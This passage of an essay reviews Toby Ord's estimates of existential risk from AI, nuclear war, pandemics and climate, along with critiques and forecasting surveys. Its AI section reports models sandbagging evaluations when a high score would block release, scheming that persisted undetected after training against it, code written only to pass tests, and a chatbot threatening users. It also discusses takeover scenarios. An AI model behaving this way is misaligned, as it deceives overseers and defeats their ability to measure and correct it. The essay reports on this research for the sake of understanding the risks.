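Grilo also rates AI as more dangerous than nuclear war. He puts the risk of extinction from AI at about 1 in 100,000 per year, which would be 1 in 1,000 over a century. That is a hundredth of Ord's figure for AI, but more than a million times Grilo's own figure for nuclear war.

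### The optimizer's curse

A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, argued in June 2026 that the risk ranked highest is likely to have been overestimated, because overestimated risks tend to rise in any ranking. This is known as the optimizer's curse. For example, if one threat has a true risk of 1 per cent and another 0.25 per cent, a researcher who estimates the first at 1.1 per cent and the second at 2 per cent will rank the lesser threat higher.

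To see how large the effect could be, titotal simulated a researcher ranking 100 threats. The threats' true risks followed a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so threats ten times as dangerous were ten times rarer. The simulated researcher's estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. Over thousands of runs, the threat it ranked highest typically had an estimated risk of 1 in 100 and a true risk nearer 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

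That number depends heavily on the settings. It fell to about 1,000 with 10 threats and rose to about a million with 1,000 threats. The size of the researcher's errors matters even more. Under titotal's power law, Bayes' theorem implies that the average correction is about 2.3 times the square of the typical error, with both measured in orders of magnitude. A typical error of two orders of magnitude calls for a correction of nine, more than the model's whole range, so the top threat ends up close to the minimum. If the typical error is only the factor of 3 that Ord mentions, the correction is also about a factor of 3, and his 1 in 10 for AI becomes roughly 1 in 30.

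The result depends just as much on the power law. With titotal's minimum, the chance that a given threat truly has a risk of 1 in 10 or more is one in a million, and the chance that any of the 100 does is 1 in 10,000. The simulation therefore starts from a strong presumption that Ord is wrong about AI, and someone who rejects that presumption has little reason to accept the result. titotal chose the power law because earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but admits that this is the weakest part of the argument. Those patterns describe large and small events of the same kind, whereas Ord compares different kinds of hazard.

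Unlike Fodor and Grilo, titotal challenges the ranking of AI above nuclear war. In another simulation, half the threats were "speculative", with estimates subject to errors of two orders of magnitude, and half were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord rates AI 100 times as risky as nuclear war, so titotal thinks he could keep both estimates and still reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater risk. This result depends on the same power law.

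A different risk usually comes out on top each time the simulation is run, yet most people who rank existential risks put AI at or near the top. titotal argues that they agree because they have influenced one another and share the same early mistake. Comparing their rankings with those of forecasters outside that community partly tests this explanation.

### What other forecasters say

The largest comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October, specialists in each hazard and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the risks up to 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at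 1 per cent.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe in 100 years | Superforecasters' median: extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |

The superforecasters agreed with Ord that AI is the greatest of these risks, but they ranked nuclear war above engineered pandemics. Ord rates the risk from AI 100 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters rated it about 5 times as high. Part of the difference arises because Ord's AI figure includes futures in which people survive under a machine's control. The specialists were closer to Ord on AI, with a median of 3 per cent, but their median for nuclear war was 0.55 per cent, more than five times his figure. Their median for AI was also about five times their median for nuclear war.

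About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, which may have raised their estimates for AI. Only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had, so their ranking is some evidence against titotal's idea that AI ranks first only because one community spread its mistake. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for the other hazards, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general.

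The wording of the question may also have affected the size of the answers. In a separate survey of the public, estimates were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts for 2100. The institute plans to compare the participants' forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 with what happens. Early results may reveal little about who is right on AI risk, because the people most and least worried about it largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. One commenter noticed that some of the best performers in a 2023 forecasting contest gave higher figures for AI risk than the average superforecaster,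 but warned that the sample was tiny.

The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this spread in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments should not rely on such numbers because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a sound theory to base them on. If the spread is a guide to the experts' errors, a typical error is a factor of about 18. This is between Ord's factor of 3 and titotal's factor of 100, and under titotal's power law it would still require a correction by a factor in the thousands.

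People who work on these risks gave much higher figures in a more recent survey. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. The question covered every cause, so the median should be compared with Ord's total of 1 in 6, not his 1 in 10 for AI. Respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and one would not count a future in which AI ruled but human values still shaped events. Another put the chance of extinction alone below 10 per cent.

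The organisers had invited people who already thought these risks were serious, and published only the answers of those who consented. One critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30 per cent of the thinking in the field. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk. It does not show how the risk ranks against others, because nobody asked the respondents to compare hazards. About 73 per cent of them wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, a danger that Ord's 1 in 10 estimate may not include.

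## Ord's 2024 update and what has happened since

In February 2024 Ord gave a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, on how the risks had changed since he wrote the book. He judged that existential risk from climate change had fallen and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He called pandemics and AI mixed, with many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. Rounded this way, 1 in 1,000 covers everything from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 320, so a risk could double or halve without changing the table.

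### Climate change

Ord divides the damage from climate change into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming the carbon causes, and how much harm the warming does. He had good news about the first two.

Scientists often describe future emissions using four standard pathways, and many of the direst predictions assume the highest, RCP 8.5. Ord said the world is clearly not on that path and is heading somewhere between the lowest two. Many people had hoped for faster cuts, but most of the existential risk comes from the worst cases, so even a move towards the middle of the range reduces it.

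The second piece of news was about climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. The doubling would cause about 1.2°C by itself, and feedbacks such as water vapour and clouds would add an amount that is hard to estimate. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which had hardly changed in 40 years. That left about a 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4.5°C, and Ord thought much of the existential risk from climate change came from that possibility. The IPCC has now narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and thinks it 95 per cent likely that the true value is below 5°C.

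Ord points out that people made the world safer by emitting less than they otherwise would have, whereas the narrower range only showed that the danger had always been smaller than scientists feared.

The talk left out the third step, where a commenter on the published version pointed out bad news. Between its 2014 and 2022 assessments, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects serious harm, in some cases by about a degree. The commenter still expected the fall in likely warming to matter more, and was a little suspicious of the chart showing the change because governments approve the summary it comes from. Another commenter doubted that politics had distorted the summary, but found such charts hard to interpret because the IPCC does not clearly define "high" risk. Ord, who had not seen the chart, called it a serious negative update. He said that a long run of unusually hot weather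 also worried him, and that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate.

The first commenter later replied with an analysis by the website Carbon Brief, which found the recent warming to be within the range that climate models predict. The chart is also weak evidence about existential risk, because it concerns harms far short of the end of civilisation. Suppose that Ord's 1 in 1,000 combines a 10 per cent chance of extreme warming with a 1 per cent chance that humanity would not recover from it. If the first number halved, the second would have to double to keep the risk the same, and the chart gives little reason to double it. "Down" therefore still seems right for existential risk, though "mixed" is a fair description of climate damage in general.

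### Nuclear war

In the book, Ord wrote that it seemed "almost unthinkable" that great powers would fight each other this decade. Then Russia invaded Ukraine. Ord cited the calls for a no-fly zone, which could have led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other, and both countries' threats of nuclear retaliation. He thought the danger was much worse than anyone had expected when he was writing the book, though it had eased since its peak and had not reached the level of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

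The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, stopped funding it, and experts had to leave the field. Some of this work had helped to persuade the American government to create New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The Biden administration renewed the treaty at the last minute, but it could not be renewed again, and it expired in February 2026. Ord had expected a replacement to be difficult to negotiate while relations were so bad. He thought stockpiles, which had been falling since 1986, would most likely start to rise.

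The end of the treaty allows a build-up but does not guarantee one. One of Ord's main reasons for giving nuclear war a low figure was that no known effect of a war fought with current arsenals would cause extinction. Larger arsenals would weaken that reason. The table below shows how the risk would change if Ord's two factors rose. Only the first row comes from Ord.

| Chance of full-scale nuclear war | Chance that such a war ends human potential | Existential risk |
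|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 2% | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 33% | 1 in 30, level with engineered pandemics |

Greater tension alone would not change the ranking. Even if nuclear war became twice as likely, arsenals would have to grow enough to make each war about 17 times as dangerous to humanity's future before the risk from nuclear war matched that from engineered pandemics.

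AI could make nuclear war more likely. In a July 2026 interview, summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord criticised the idea that the United States should build superintelligence first and use it to disarm China. If China saw that its nuclear weapons were about to become useless, it would have a strong incentive to strike before that happened. Ord compared this to President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, which gave the Soviet Union a similar incentive.

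### Pandemics

Ord thought Covid-19, which was never an existential risk, exposed serious weaknesses. He had written in the book that people would unite against a clear and present danger. They did at first, but after a few months they divided along the usual national and political lines. He had admired the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but felt that neither lived up to its reputation.

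Biosecurity experts had expected governments to panic and overspend on protection, then lose interest, but Ord saw no panic stage. Spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. Ord's total of 1 in 6 assumes that near misses will make people act, yet Covid-19 killed millions of people and produced a weaker response than he expected.

The speed of vaccine development was the good surprise. Ord said that no one had ever developed a vaccine in less than 10 years, and that experts thought one for Covid-19 would take at least two, but several were ready within a year. A commenter objected that a vaccine for the 1957 flu pandemic took about six months. Ord replied that he had meant diseases with no existing vaccine.

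He was also excited about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with databases of known organisms. Regular tests of waste water could reveal a new pathogen before anybody had symptoms. Ord suggested that if China had had this technology in 2019, it would probably have acted quickly. Another commenter pointed out that China did have it. Researchers there used it to identify a new coronavirus in a patient admitted to a Wuhan hospital on 26 December 2019. Ord accepted the correction and said he was puzzled that China had not responded more strongly, given its experience with the related disease SARS.

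Cleaner air does not have this weakness. Ord noted that surprisingly few people caught Covid-19 on planes, even when they sat near someone infected, and credited much of this to the planes' air filters. Offices and schools could install similar filters, or lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs. These would work against new and engineered pathogens from the first day of an outbreak, reduce colds and flu in the meantime, and give no help to an attacker.

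Ord weighed these gains against continuing research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, and against the effect of AI. Much of his pandemic estimate depends on the spread of dangerous skills, which language models speed up by making expert knowledge easier to get. Ord did not regard this as a new kind of risk, since biotechnology was already spreading.

According to the Longterm Wiki, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent per year, rising to 1.5 per cent with advances in AI. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics probably should not rise by the same factor of five, which would take it from 1 in 30 to 1 in 6, above his figure for AI. Most epidemics would leave civilisation intact, and Ord had already allowed for dangerous skills spreading over the century, so AI may bring forward a danger that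 he had largely counted.

The risk also depends on whom AI helps. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in January 2026 suggests that AI biology tools give the most dangerous help to "mid-tier" actors, not amateurs. If so, the number of capable people will grow more slowly than if AI could make anyone an expert, but those who become capable will have needed less help.

### AI: from agents to language models and back

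When Ord wrote the book, the most advanced AI systems were agents that learned to win games such as Go through reinforcement learning, and his takeover scenario assumed a system of this kind. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a text. Ord argued that these are not inherently agents, so his scenario did not directly apply to them. They were closer to the AI he had found less worrying in 2020, which only answers questions. He hoped that companies might use advanced non-agent AI to help make agents safe, or that governments might ban advanced agents and allow other AI.

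Language models also made it easier to teach a machine what people value, which was one of the problems Ord raised in the book. They were trained on about a trillion words of human writing, much of it about people judging each other's behaviour, whereas a system that plays Go learns nothing about human values. Ord thought the remaining challenge was to make language models care about those values.

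He also thought progress might slow, because a system that learns by imitating human writing is pulled towards the human level and may stop there. It might know more subjects than any person and write faster, but Ord thought "without some new approach" it might not surpass the best people in each field.

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Ord explained that companies now train a model on human text first and then use reinforcement learning. Models learn quickly from text because they learn something from every word, whereas a whole game of Go reveals only who won. Reinforcement learning then takes the model past the human level on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. It also makes the models "more like agents again", which Ord called sad because a system that seeks rewards may work against the people who give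 them.

Results in mathematics have since provided evidence against a plateau. In July 2026 Ord was impressed that AI had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, using a previously unknown link between two areas of mathematics. Wiblin reports that Ord did not think AI had yet shown the creativity to choose interesting questions or invent new branches of mathematics, though he accepted that it might eventually.

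A plateau is still possible in work that a computer cannot check. Ord gives the example of an AI learning to run a café, which might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to make money. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that halving a model's remaining errors takes a million times as much computing power. The takeover in his book needs some skills that a computer can check, such as breaking into another machine, and others that it cannot easily check, such as planning how to manipulate a president.

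The evidence on whether models care about human values is worrying. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord described how Apollo Research, which studies AI deception, tested OpenAI's model o3. The model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be being tested. When it had information that a high score would prevent its release, it deliberately did badly. OpenAI also tried to train this kind of scheming out of a model, using a detector to find it. By the end of training, the detector found nothing, but the model was still scheming. Ord added that models that can see how a program will be tested sometimes write one that passes those tests and does nothing else.

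Researchers know about much of this behaviour because the models reason in ordinary language that people can read. Nobody planned this as a safety measure, and Ord considers it extraordinarily lucky. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks that research that makes models meaningfully more capable but their reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done.

Ord now describes four main scenarios: an AI takeover, a takeover by people using AI, human extinction caused by technologies that AI helps someone develop, such as biological weapons, and a gradual loss of power to AI systems that outcompete people for work and money. The comfort he took in 2020 from AI without goals applies mainly to an AI takeover. Even an AI that only answers questions could help someone develop a dangerous weapon. Ord does not know which scenario is the most likely, and says that some attempts to prevent one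 make others worse.

### Racing and self-improvement

Ord thought that competition between companies had clearly made AI more dangerous. In 2023 Microsoft tried to challenge Google's search engine with a chatbot that threatened some of its users. Ord thought the chatbot was imitating a vengeful character rather than seeking revenge itself, but he saw its release as a sign of what could happen when companies rush. Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and putting new models into products faster. Ord feared that large companies with less understanding of the risks would push their researchers to make riskier releases and make it harder to stop.

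Ord contrasted this with the rapid growth in government interest. In late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. Ord said existential risk from AI had gone from an academic concern to a major topic in global politics within 16 months.

By 2026 Ord had turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In older accounts, a program rewrote itself overnight, leaving no chance for anyone to correct a mistake. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that the process now looks gradual, with people and AI working together, and that this is "somewhat safer". He thinks a runaway explosion in ability is unlikely but credible.

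Even a moderate acceleration worries Ord. Safety research might not speed up as much as the rest, and a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to the models it helps to build. Society might also skip the stage at which AI causes serious but manageable harm, which is when people usually learn to regulate a technology. A company one year ahead of its rivals could suddenly be five years ahead, which would encourage everyone to race. Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence until society sees a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks the United States and China could eventually agree on one as the danger becomes easier to see.

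### Whether the 1 in 10 still stands

In November 2025, Ord was asked whether the case for existential risk from AI was still speculative. He said it was "certainly less speculative now", although some able researchers still think the danger is overblown. He also said that AI currently poses the most risk, especially this decade. He did not give a new estimate of that risk, but he gave dates in July 2026.

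Wiblin reports that Ord's median date for "transformative AI" is 2038. Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80 per cent range runs from about three years to more than 100, and he told 80,000 Hours that there is about a 20 per cent chance it will arrive within five years.

These dates affect the first of the two factors behind Ord's 1 in 10 estimate, which was a 50 per cent chance of AI more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years. He now gives roughly the same odds for a similar kind of AI by 2038, so his chance for the whole century must be higher. It cannot be much above 90 per cent, because his range implies at least a 10 per cent chance that such AI takes more than 100 years.

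Raising the first factor to 90 per cent and keeping the second, the chance of losing control, at 20 per cent gives a risk of 18 per cent. This is an illustration, not Ord's estimate. The second factor would have to fall to about 11 per cent to bring the total back to 1 in 10, and to about 3.7 per cent to match the risk from engineered pandemics. Gradual progress and readable reasoning are reasons to lower the second factor, but the return of agents and their behaviour in tests are reasons to leave it unchanged.
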